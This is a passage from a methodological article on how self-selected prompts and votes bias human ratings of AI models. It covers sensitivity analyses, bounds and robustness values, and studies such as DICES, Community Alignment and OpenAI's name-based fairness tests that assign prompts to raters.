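$$\frac{1}{\Lambda} \le \frac{e(x,y)\,/\,(1-e(x,y))}{e(x)\,/\,(1-e(x))} \le \Lambda$$

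When Λ (lambda) is 1, the recorded features fully explain which votes are missing. For any larger value, a computer finds the highest and lowest results the limit allows. With two possible votes, the highest result for A comes from giving every vote for A as much weight as possible and every other vote as little as possible. If the data contain only a small fraction of the votes people could have cast, this multiplies the odds of a vote for A by Λ², while the lowest result divides them by Λ².

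| Λ | A's share of political votes, group 1 | A's share of political votes, group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% |
| 1.12 | 35% to 46% | 25% to 35% |
| 1.5 | 23% to 60% | 16% to 49% |

The ranges meet at a Λ of about 1.12, so a fairly slight hidden imbalance could produce a ten-point gap if it worked in opposite directions in the two groups. An analyst would need a good reason to rule out such an imbalance before claiming a difference in taste.

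Tan's ranges did not include random error. Zhao and colleagues accounted for it by repeating the calculation on many random resamples of the data. In their simulations, the 90% intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time, except when some probabilities of being observed were close to zero. The method is therefore least reliable where overlap is poor.

### The robustness value

The *robustness value* is the share of variation that a hidden factor would have to explain in both group membership and the votes, beyond what the measured factors explain, to remove the whole difference. Cinelli and Hazlett designed it for linear regression in *Making sense of sensitivity* (2020).

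The first step is to find how much of the variation in votes the groups account for. With equally many political votes from each group, the gap of ten points accounts for 0.1² ÷ 4 = 0.0025. The variation within the groups is the average of 0.4 × 0.6 and 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.225. The ratio of the two is *f*²:

$$f^2 = \frac{0.0025}{0.225} = 0.0111$$

An analyst with a regression table can get *f* by dividing the *t*-value of the group difference by the square root of the degrees of freedom. The robustness value is then

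$$RV = \frac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{f^4 + 4f^2} - f^2\right) = 10\%$$

A hidden factor that explains less than 10% of both cannot remove the gap, and one that explains more than 10% of both can. If one share is above 10% and the other below, the analyst has to check whether

$$\sqrt{R^2_{\text{vote}} \times \frac{R^2_{\text{group}}}{1-R^2_{\text{group}}}} \ge f$$

where each *R*² is the share that the hidden factor explains. Difficulty explains 6.7% of the variation in group membership and 15.6% of the remaining variation in votes. The left side comes to 0.105, exactly equal to *f*, as it should, because difficulty accounts for the whole gap.

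Collecting more votes does not raise the robustness value. Cinelli and Hazlett also define a stricter version, which measures how strong a hidden factor must be to make a difference statistically insignificant. This value rises from 6.0% with 1,000 political votes from each group to 9.6% with 100,000, but it can never exceed 10%. A very small *p*-value is therefore little evidence that a difference would survive accounting for hidden factors.

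Whether 10% is a lot depends on how strongly groups differ in what they ask. In PRISM, demographics and the assigned theme together explained an average of 3% of the variation in whether a prompt belonged to a topic. A hidden feature that was linked to the group about that strongly and applied to half of all prompts would describe about 59% of one group's prompts and 41% of the other's. The table shows how much the feature would have to change A's win rate to produce a gap on its own.

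| A's share in the two groups | Robustness value | Change in A's win rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 40% and 30% | 10% | 58 points |
| 55% and 50% | 4.9% | 29 points |

GPT-4's win rate against Llama 2 differed by 44 points between programming games and film recommendations. A change of 29 points is therefore quite possible when two models have different strengths, but a change of 58 points would be extraordinary, so a gap of five points is weak evidence of a difference in taste, while a gap of ten points is harder to dismiss. However, 3% is an average for single topics, and several hidden features could add up. In the invented example, difficulty was linked to the group more than twice as strongly as that average.

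### Comparing a hidden factor with measured ones

Another way to judge a robustness value is *benchmarking*, which compares the hidden factor with one the researchers measured. Cinelli and Hazlett illustrate this with a study from Darfur, in which civilians injured in attacks on their villages later held more favourable attitudes to peace. The robustness value was 13.9%. Attackers singled out women for sexual violence, so gender was probably the strongest influence on who was harmed within a village. A hidden factor as strong as gender would explain 12% of the remaining variation in attitudes and 1% of that in injury, which is not enough to remove the effect. A factor three times as strong would still leave about a third of the effect, though what remained might not be statistically significant.

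For live feedback, topic is the obvious benchmark. In the earlier example, recipes made up 80% of group 1's prompts and 20% of group 2's, so topic explained 36% of the variation in group membership. If groups differ that much in topic, it would be rash to assume that their prompts are equally difficult. A poor benchmark can make a result look safe. If an analyst used the day of the week, for example, a hidden factor would have to be many times stronger than the benchmark to change the result, but that wouldn't show that the result was safe.

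It is also a mistake to read the benchmark's strength straight from the regression. Cinelli and Hazlett simulated a treatment that had no effect and a hidden factor exactly as strong as a measured one. The regression gave an effect of 0.5. The informal comparison suggested that including a factor like the measured one would lower this to 0.31, but their corrected method correctly lowered it to zero. One reason the informal comparison fails is that both factors influence the treatment, which makes it a collider. Cinelli and Hazlett also decline to name a safe robustness value, because what counts as safe depends on how well the researchers understand why the groups differ.

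A rater's age or gender stays the same across all of that person's votes, which complicates the analysis of panels. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) adapts the robustness value to such data by using the average outcome in each cluster. In PRISM, each participant would be a cluster, so question difficulty would matter only if one group's members asked harder questions on average.

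Comparisons between randomly drawn models need a different calculation, because the concern is whether the result applies to other prompts. *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (2026) deals with the equivalent problem in medicine, where a trial's participants differ from the patients a doctor wants to treat. A hidden factor matters only if it affects both who is in the trial and how well the treatment works. The paper multiplies the shares of variation that the factor explains in each and compares the product with a robustness value. For a leaderboard, the two shares would measure how well the factor explains which prompts reach the site and how A's lead varies between prompts.

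### When one group never asks

These methods assume that the groups ask for some of the same things. If group 2 never asks for recipes, any figure for its taste in recipes is an assumption. The economist Charles Manski instead calculates the result for every possible value of the missing figure.

Suppose A wins 40% of group 2's political prompts. On an even mix of recipes and politics, its share would be

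$$0.5 \times 40\% + 0.5 \times r$$

where *r* is the unknown share on recipes. If *r* is 0%, the result is 20%, and if it is 100%, the result is 70%. Group 1's share of 55% lies within this range, so group 2 might like A up to 35 points less than group 1 does or up to 15 points more. The data can't even settle which group likes A more.

Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026) prove in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* that no narrower range is valid without further assumptions. For a yes-or-no vote, the width of the range equals the missing share, here 50 points. The same calculation applies to visitors who leave without voting. In the earlier case of 100 visitors, 40 voted for A, 20 voted for B and 40 left, so A's true share could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. This range includes the correct figure of 50%, while the plain vote count gives 67%.

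An analyst can narrow the range with an explicit assumption. If the rate at which group 2 prefers A's recipes were within 15 points of group 1's 70%, A's share in group 2 would lie between 47.5% and 62.5%. Readers who find 15 points too optimistic can substitute their own figure.

Text from the conversations can also narrow the ranges. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong had language models read customer-service dialogues and assess how satisfied the customers were. The assessments can be inaccurate, as long as they are unrelated to whether customers left a rating, among customers with the same true rating and recorded features. In tests that combined real dialogues with simulated missing ratings, the ranges narrowed by about 89%.

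The gain will be smaller if the language model is a poor judge of what people like. When Kawano and colleagues asked GPT-5-nano to predict PRISM's ratings, its scores for the answers participants chose and those they rejected differed by only about 5 points, compared with about 28 in the participants' own ratings. The method also works only on conversations that took place, so it could help with visitors who asked for a recipe and left, but not with recipes that group 2 never requested.

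### Why more votes do not cure the error

Meng's formula for the error in a self-selected sample can be rearranged to give the size of a random sample that would be equally accurate:

$$n_{\text{random}} = \frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{1}{\rho^2}$$

Here *f* is the fraction of all cases that are in the data, and ρ is the correlation between the outcome and being in the data.

Suppose a million visitors compare models A and B, and exactly half prefer each. Of those who prefer A, 11% vote, and of those who prefer B, 9% do. The site receives 55,000 votes for A and 45,000 for B, so A appears to lead by 55% to 45%. The correlation between voting and preferring A is only 0.033, and *f* is 0.1. The formula gives

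$$n_{\text{random}} = \frac{0.1}{0.9} \times \frac{1}{0.033^2} \approx 100$$

The 100,000 votes are no more accurate than 100 votes from randomly chosen visitors, which would also typically give a result that is off by five points.

If ten million people visit and behave the same way, the site will receive a million votes, and A will still have 55%. The usual margin of error will shrink from 0.3 to 0.1 points, but it will still be centered on the wrong figure. Kawano and colleagues quote Meng's summary of this paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." Self-selection keeps the correlation at 0.033 however many people visit, whereas a random draw from a million visitors would typically leave a correlation of about 0.001 by chance, and less as the number of visitors grew.

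A higher voting rate doesn't necessarily help either. If 55% of A's supporters and 45% of B's voted, half of all visitors would have voted and A would still get 55% of the vote. Similarly, more votes wouldn't remove the effect of hidden difficulty. With ten times as many political votes, A would still win 40% in group 1 and 30% in group 2.

### What studies of AI feedback report

No 2025 or 2026 study of human feedback on AI appears to have reported a Γ, a Λ, an E-value or a robustness value for a difference between models or groups. In work on rankings, the closest equivalent is the range of possible scores that Frauen and colleagues suggest. The omission is common in other fields too. Cinelli and Hazlett examined 64 papers that drew causal conclusions without a randomised experiment, all published in 2017 in three leading political science journals, and found that only four included a formal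 sensitivity analysis.

The nearest equivalent, Morandi and Viswanathan's *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026), concerns who leaves a rating. They simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks on UltraFeedback, treating GPT-4's scores as the truth, and varied the strength of the selection from a ratio of 1:1 to 30:1. When they estimated the share of good answers, the plain average of the clicks was wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their best method was wrong by 4 to 13 points, but it needed outside information about how often users click thumbs-up and how much more often they click thumbs-down. Similar methods with only vague assumptions about these rates were wrong by 22 to 33 points.

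Suppose 1,000 conversations produce 20 thumbs-up and 40 thumbs-down. Perhaps 800 users were satisfied, and 2.5% of them clicked, compared with 20% of the dissatisfied users. Or perhaps only a third were satisfied, and all users were equally likely to click, at 6%. Both accounts fit the data exactly, so choosing between them requires information beyond the clicks.

Morandi and Viswanathan did not study prompt choice, but analysts could do so with existing data. For HUMAINE's age gap, they could calculate a robustness value from a regression that includes topic, then use the topic and task labels as benchmarks. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) relays advice to base assumptions about a hidden factor on what experts in the subject find plausible. With prompts, experts could measure how much the age groups differ in difficulty, rather than guess, by grading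 a few hundred randomly selected prompts from each group without knowing who wrote them.

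## Studies that assign the prompts

A sensitivity analysis can only calculate how strong a hidden difference between two groups' prompts would have to be to explain a gap between their ratings. Giving both groups the same prompts removes any such difference. Several teams have collected data this way. None appears to have measured how much of a gap between groups comes from the prompts people choose, but one of their datasets could be used for a first attempt.

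### Many raters for the same conversation

The simplest approach is to show every rater the same conversations. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (*DICES Dataset*, 2023) asked 123 people in the United States whether a chatbot's last reply was safe in each of 350 conversations. They excluded 19 raters who had rushed or given every conversation the same label, which left 104 ratings per conversation, compared with three to five in most datasets of this kind. A second set of 990 conversations has 60 to 70 ratings per conversation, from raters in India and the United States, but each rater saw only part of the set.

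Other people had written the conversations, with instructions to provoke the chatbot into saying something unsafe. About 22% of the 350 conversations were about race and 14% about politics. The raters answered 16 questions about each reply, and a "yes" to any of them counted as judging the reply unsafe. They judged 33% of replies unsafe and were unsure about 6%. HUMAINE's participants, who mostly discussed everyday subjects, usually rated the models as tied on safety.

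In DICES, all raters judged the same text, so differences between groups can't come from their choice of prompts. Aroyo and colleagues compared how much raters of the same race agreed with one another. When they counted how many raters gave their group's most common answer, White raters agreed most and multiracial raters least. On a measure of inter-rater reliability, Latino raters agreed most. Such measures usually subtract the agreement expected by chance, which may explain the different result. For example, two people who each label a random 90% of replies safe will agree 82% of the time by chance.

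These results describe how much opinions vary within each group. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) examined whether some groups are stricter than others, using multilevel models, which estimate the effects of several traits and their combinations at once. Safety ratings did not clearly vary by race alone or by gender alone. But women reported fewer safety risks than men among Asian raters, and more than men among White and South Asian raters. Opposite differences like these can cancel out in an overall comparison of women and men. HUMAINE's statistical model could miss such a pattern because it assumes that the effects of age, ethnicity and politics simply add together.

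But such combined groups are small. The 350 conversations in DICES have 36,400 usable ratings from only 104 people, of whom 21 are Asian and 25 White. Suppose the share of replies a person calls unsafe typically differs from their group's average by 20 percentage points. The difference between the Asian and White averages would then have a margin of error of about 12 points. Showing each person more conversations would hardly reduce it, because the uncertainty comes from which people took part.

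At a median of two minutes per conversation, the 350 conversations already took each rater roughly 12 hours, or about 1,400 hours across all raters.

DICES also compares the raters with Google's own safety experts. The majority of raters disagreed with the expert label on 34% of the conversations. In nearly all of these (30% of all conversations), the expert called the reply unsafe and the majority called it safe. The experts write the guidelines that raters normally follow, so they may have been applying company policy while the raters gave their own opinions. Either way, both groups judged the same replies to the same provocations.

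### Assigned and self-written prompts from the same people

Unlike DICES, Meta's Community Alignment dataset has both assigned and chosen prompts, so the two can be compared. Zhang, Milli and colleagues hired 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India during 2025 for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026). Each person picked the best of four answers, first for prompts the researchers supplied and then for their own. The median participant completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 supplied prompts, whereas PRISM has one rater per prompt, apart from chance repeats.

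When the same people rate answers to both their own prompts and supplied ones, an analyst can estimate both the overall group difference and the same-prompt group difference. Suppose that on their own prompts, Brazilians pick the warmest answer 60% of the time and French people 50%, a gap of ten points. If the gap on the supplied prompts is only four points, the other six come from something that changed between the two tasks other than who took part.

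But choice might not account for all six points. Everyone judged the supplied prompts first, so people may have been more practised, or more tired, by the time they wrote their own. The topics also differed by design. The researchers told people to write about something important to them or related to their values, such as religion, family or politics. The supplied prompts covered everyday tasks like travel plans and professional writing, and the researchers had excluded politics and health. So a larger gap on self-written prompts might only show that people disagree more about topics like religion than about everyday tasks.

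An analyst could reduce this problem by comparing only prompts on subjects that appear in both sets, although people who choose to write about travel may differ from those who don't. It would be better to have other participants judge a random sample of the self-written prompts. The data can't be used to compare AI models because one model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote all the answers. An analyst would have to label the answers by features such as warmth or length and compare how often each group picks answers with those features.

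Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. Zhang and colleagues list the relationship between what people ask and which answers they prefer as a subject for future work.

They did, however, run a separate survey with randomly assigned prompts. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the same five countries, matched to the national population on traits such as age, gender and education. Each person judged a random 20 of 60 everyday prompts, so each prompt received about 1,000 judgments per country. For most prompts, the answers differed on one of two scales from research on values. One scale runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from emphasizing economic and physical security to emphasizing self-expression.

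Preferences varied widely within every country but differed little between the five countries. This is surprising because researchers developed the two scales to describe differences between countries. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the prompts were too ordinary to bring those differences out. The original surveys include questions about God, abortion and national pride, while these prompts were requests for help with things like a headline or a wedding toast. The result is good evidence that national differences are small on these 60 prompts, but not that they would be small on prompts about abortion.

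The main analysis also left out every case in which a participant picked the model's default answer over the three answers written to represent different values. This brings back some of the selection that random assignment had removed. If people in one country tend to pick the default on family questions, their remaining votes will include fewer family questions. Zhang and colleagues also published results that include these cases.

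Assigning prompts helps little if all the answers are alike. When the researchers sampled four answers independently, as is usual, only 15% of the sets of four contained an answer that leaned towards traditional values, and 30% contained one that leaned towards security. Two groups with opposite views on tradition could vote identically on most of these sets. When the researchers asked a model for four answers that "represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60% and 53%. They used this method for Community Alignment, so its groups have more chances to disagree than they would in an ordinary chat.

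### The same message under a different name

A chatbot may also answer the same question differently depending on who seems to be asking. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) tested this at OpenAI. ChatGPT can store a user's name and take it into account in later conversations. The team took the opening messages of real conversations and had six models answer each one under different names, typical of women or men, or of different ethnic groups in the United States.

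One message asked for 5 projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. The mix of education and engineering projects depended on the user's name. When the researchers changed "5" to "some", this difference disappeared. A test with a single wording could therefore have missed or exaggerated the problem.

Because a chatbot's answers vary at random, one pair of answers proves little. If both names got education half the time and engineering half the time, a quarter of random pairs would match the stereotype, with education for the woman and engineering for the man, and another quarter would reverse it. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtract one rate from the other:

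$$H = P(\text{pair fits a harmful stereotype}) - P(\text{pair reverses it})$$

In this example *H* is zero, as it should be, since the name makes no difference.

GPT-4o judged the answers, because the messages were private and there were too many for people to read. It found no significant differences in the quality of the answers by gender or race. The net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% on a random sample of English messages. It was highest for open-ended tasks such as writing a story, where it exceeded 2% for the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and stayed below 1% for the others. On 50 pairs of answers to public prompts, the correlation between GPT-4o's gender ratings and those of human raters was 0.86. For comparisons between Hispanic and White names it was only 0.34, so the results on race are less certain.

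Two groups' ratings can differ because the groups write different prompts, get different answers to the same prompts, or judge the same answers differently. The name test isolates differences in the answers to the same prompts.

| | Prompts | Answers to the same prompt | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of chosen prompts | Differ between groups | May differ | Differ |
| DICES | Same | Same | Differ |
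| Name test | Same | May differ | Same |

The small effects suggest that a user's name adds little to gaps in satisfaction between men and women who use these models. They don't show whether men and women like different answers, because no users judged the answers. The test is even less relevant to a site like Arena, where the models don't normally know the visitor's name.

The message itself can still contain clues about the user's group. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that people in different groups write differently and ask about different things, and that changing the name can't reveal bias caused by these differences. They cite research in which GPT-4 was less accurate when a profile described the user as having limited English or less education. A researcher could test for bias from writing style by rewriting the same request in several styles and sending each version to the model.

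The team replayed only the opening message, because a different first answer might have led the user to write something else next. OpenAI still runs tests of this kind and included a first-person fairness evaluation in the GPT-5.6 system card, which describes the model's safety tests.

### Drawing prompts from real conversations

Zhang and colleagues had a language model write 1,146 prompts. Eloundou and colleagues drew theirs from ChatGPT's traffic, using a random sample of 100,000 messages for the overall results. They also collected up to 20,000 messages for each of 66 tasks, so rare tasks make up a larger share of those samples than of real use. Their averages for broad fields such as education or travel also weight every task equally. These averages help find problems in rare tasks, but they don't describe a typical user's experience.

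Kawano and colleagues recommend *probability sampling*, in which every prompt has a known, non-zero chance of selection. A researcher can then sample rare prompts more heavily and still estimate the typical user's experience by weighting the votes.

Prompts picked to be the most informative may work no better than a random sample. Kawano and colleagues cite tests of several methods that choose a small set of benchmark questions and predict a model's full score from its answers. None consistently beat a random subset when a new model was more accurate than the models used to develop the method.

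Random draws from real traffic can also separate prompts from tastes. Suppose a site records which group each writer belongs to. The researcher draws a random sample of group 1's prompts and another of group 2's, then gives both samples to raters from both groups. In an earlier example, both groups gave model A 64% of their votes, but only because a difference in taste and a difference in prompts had cancelled out. With the exchanged prompts, the results would be:

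| | Prompts from group 1 | Prompts from group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by group 1 | 64% | 46% |
| Judged by group 2 | 82% | 64% |

Ordinary feedback contains only the two 64% figures. The full table shows that group 2 rates A 18 points higher than group 1 does on either set of prompts, and that A scores 18 points lower on group 2's prompts than on group 1's, whichever group is judging.

The researcher doesn't need to label the prompts to get this result, because a random sample of a group's prompts has about the same mix of difficulty, length, wording and unrecorded features as all of that group's prompts. In the example where hidden difficulty left a false gap of five points after weighting by topic, exchanging the prompts would have removed the gap.

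The sample needs enough prompts as well as enough raters. If model A's share of the vote typically varies by 20 points from prompt to prompt, an average over 36 prompts will typically be off by 3.3 points, no matter how many people judge each prompt. With 400 prompts, the error falls to one point. The error is smaller when comparing groups on the same prompts, because an unusual prompt affects both groups.

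Human ratings are expensive, so Kawano and colleagues combine them with cheaper predictions from a language model, a method called *prediction-powered inference*. The model predicts the outcome for every prompt, and people judge a random sample to correct the predictions, much as actual votes do in doubly robust estimation. Poor predictions don't bias the result, but they save little money. This is a concern here because the language model they tried on PRISM was bad at predicting people's ratings.

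Small categories will still have few votes. Kawano and colleagues address this with *smoothing*, which pulls an uncertain result towards what the other categories suggest. The weight on a category's own result is

$$\gamma = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + d}$$

where *d* is the variance of that result due to chance and σ² is how much categories really vary around the prediction. Suppose A wins 15 of 20 votes from older people on medical prompts, or 75%, while the other categories suggest 55%. If categories typically vary by five points, γ is 0.21 and the smoothed estimate is 59%. In tests on a benchmark and on graded conversations, where all the outcomes were known, this method was more accurate than using each category's own data alone.

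Smoothing can hide real differences between groups. If the prediction ignores age, for example, smoothing pulls older and younger people's results towards each other. An analyst studying age should therefore include it in the prediction or also report the unsmoothed figures.

### Letting chance decide who gets to choose

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call randomly assigning prompts and answers across a representative population the gold standard. This measures the average opinion of the whole population, including people who would never ask the question. The maker of a coding assistant may care more about people who ask about code, and may want to know how their opinions differ from everyone else's.

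Medical researchers face the same problem when a treatment works differently for the patients who would choose it. In a *patient preference trial*, some patients choose their treatment and others receive one at random. If the researchers also pick at random which patients get to choose, the two groups are alike on average, so the researchers can work out how a treatment affects people who would not have chosen it.

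The earlier example of experts and novices shows how this would work with prompts. In group 2, 18% of people ask about coding when they are free to choose, and 62.2% of those people prefer model A. If a researcher assigned coding prompts to a random sample of the whole group, 48% would prefer A. Let *c* be the share who choose coding, and let *w* be A's share of the vote. Then

$$w_{\text{others}} = \frac{w_{\text{everyone}} - c\,w_{\text{choosers}}}{1-c} = \frac{48\% - 0.18 \times 62.2\%}{0.82} = 44.9\%$$

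People in group 2 who wouldn't ask about coding therefore like A's code 17 points less than those who would. In group 1, the figure is 48% for both kinds of people. The researcher would learn that the people who ask about coding are unusual in group 2 but not in group 1, without measuring anyone's expertise.

With three or more kinds of prompt, this calculation groups together everyone who didn't choose coding. *Design, Identification, and Sensitivity Analysis for Patient Preference Trials* (Knox, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2019) proposes asking all participants for their preference first, then letting a random subset choose an option and assigning one to everyone else. If stated preferences match what people would actually choose, the researcher can estimate results for each type of chooser. If not, the method gives a range of possible values.

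De Benedictis-Kessner, Baum and colleagues (2019) used this design in *Persuading the Enemy* to study partisan news. People who watch partisan channels often hold strong views already, so their opinions alone don't show how the channels affected them. An ordinary experiment that assigns the programmes avoids this problem but mixes regular viewers with people who would never tune in. Using both conditions, the researchers found that partisan media can polarise both regular viewers and people who would not otherwise watch, and that exposure to the opposing side's media could reduce existing polarisation between audiences.

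No study of AI conversations appears to have randomly assigned people either to choose a prompt or to be given one. A simple experiment would show participants a list of real prompts of several kinds and ask which one they would most like to use. A random half would get their choice, and the other half would get a prompt drawn at random from the list. Everyone would compare answers from the same two models.

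The half that chose prompts would provide the overall group difference for choices from the list, and the half that was assigned prompts would provide the difference between groups on the same prompts. Using a list keeps the wording the same in both halves. If people wrote their own prompts, a chosen coding question and an assigned one could differ in difficulty. The researcher could also add a third condition in which people write their own prompts, and a fourth in which people judge prompts that someone in the third condition wrote.

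The table gives the rough sample sizes needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level, if each person casts one vote and votes split fairly evenly.

| Difference to detect | People needed |
|---|---|
| A gap of 10 points between two groups on the same prompts | 785 |
| A change of 10 points in the gap between chosen and assigned prompts | 3,140 |
| A change of 5 points in that gap | 12,560 |

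Detecting a change in the gap takes four times as many people as detecting a gap of the same size, because it involves four uncertain averages instead of two. Having each person judge several prompts would reduce the number of people needed. With ten votes per person and a correlation of 0.1 between one person's votes, the last two figures fall to about 600 and 2,400 people. Community Alignment had more participants than either, so a large company could afford a study of this kind.

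A study would need about 1,210 people to find the 17-point difference within group 2 if half could choose their prompts and half received coding prompts. About 420 people would be enough if the researcher asked for preferences first and then gave everyone a coding prompt. The second design depends on people knowing what they would ask, but someone who says "politics" in a survey may want a recipe when they open a chatbot.

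The design also assumes that choosing a prompt doesn't itself change how someone votes. A person who picked a question may read the answers more carefully than someone who was assigned it. To check this, the researcher can take the people who said they wanted a coding prompt and compare those who chose one with those who were assigned one at random. If they vote differently, choosing has an effect of its own.

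### What assigned prompts cost

Assigning prompts gives up the advantages that LMArena claims for letting people ask their own questions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in their survey that people might use different criteria for questions they had asked themselves.

If raters who don't care or don't understand pick an answer at random, real differences between groups look smaller. A ten-point gap becomes seven points if 30% of the votes in each group are guesses. Unequal guessing is worse, because it can create a difference where there is none. Suppose 70% of both groups would prefer A if they thought about it, but 10% of group 1 and 40% of group 2 guess. A then gets 68% in group 1 and 62% in group 2, a false gap of six points. Assigned prompts on a subject that one group knows better could easily have this effect.

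A researcher can ask raters whether they know the subject. Aroyo and colleagues asked whether each conversation was comprehensible and on a familiar topic. But discarding the unfamiliar conversations would undo part of the benefit of assigning them. If only people who know programming are left to rate coding prompts, and those people are more unusual in one group than in the other, the collider problem returns. Reporting the results both with and without the ratings of unfamiliar conversations is safer.

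Quality checks can also change who is in the sample. Zhang and colleagues removed more than 350 people who failed several checks, some of which used prompts with only one relevant answer. People over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call, and some of their work arrived late or incomplete. Even after the team selected balanced subsets, the share of people over 55 in France and Italy missed its target by more than five percentage points. Pay ranged from $28 to $90 an hour, so replacing lost participants was expensive.

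When researchers assign the prompts, their own selection can also skew the results. The conversations in DICES were all attempts to provoke the chatbot, so raters may not disagree in the same way about ordinary conversations. Zhang and colleagues favoured the types of task that had produced the most disagreement in their earlier survey, so people probably disagree less about everyday requests than they do in Community Alignment.

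When researchers assign the prompts, their choice of prompts can strongly affect the result. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) tested *PLURAL*, a dataset for training models to reflect the values of different countries, by asking 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan which of two models' answers was more typical of their country's values. Each person saw ten prompts drawn at random from a pool of 36. The researchers had picked those 36 from a benchmark of 900 because they were the prompts on which an automatic score differed most between the two models. Agarwal and colleagues point out that this makes differences more visible without favouring either model, but it may still exaggerate how often the difference matters. If one model won 70% of votes on the 36 prompts and 50% on the other 864, its share across all 900 would be only 50.8%.

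Drawing prompts at random from real traffic avoids hand-picking, but the researcher still has to decide whose traffic to use. Prompts from Arena would include a lot of programming, and prompts from compar:IA would include a lot of schoolwork. Privacy also limits the choice, because people put personal details in their messages. Eloundou and colleagues showed human raters only prompts from public datasets and left the private ones to GPT-4o. People who agree to publish their prompts may ask different things from those who don't, so the public prompts may also be a biased sample.

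Assigning the opening prompt doesn't control the rest of the conversation. In Community Alignment, participants wrote every later message themselves, even when researchers supplied the first. If two people start with the same question about a job interview, one may be discussing salary and the other anxiety by the third turn, so only votes on the first answer are strictly comparable. DICES avoids this by showing everyone a finished transcript. But its raters couldn't ask the chatbot to explain or correct itself, so a transcript is a poor test of how well a model recovers after misunderstanding someone.
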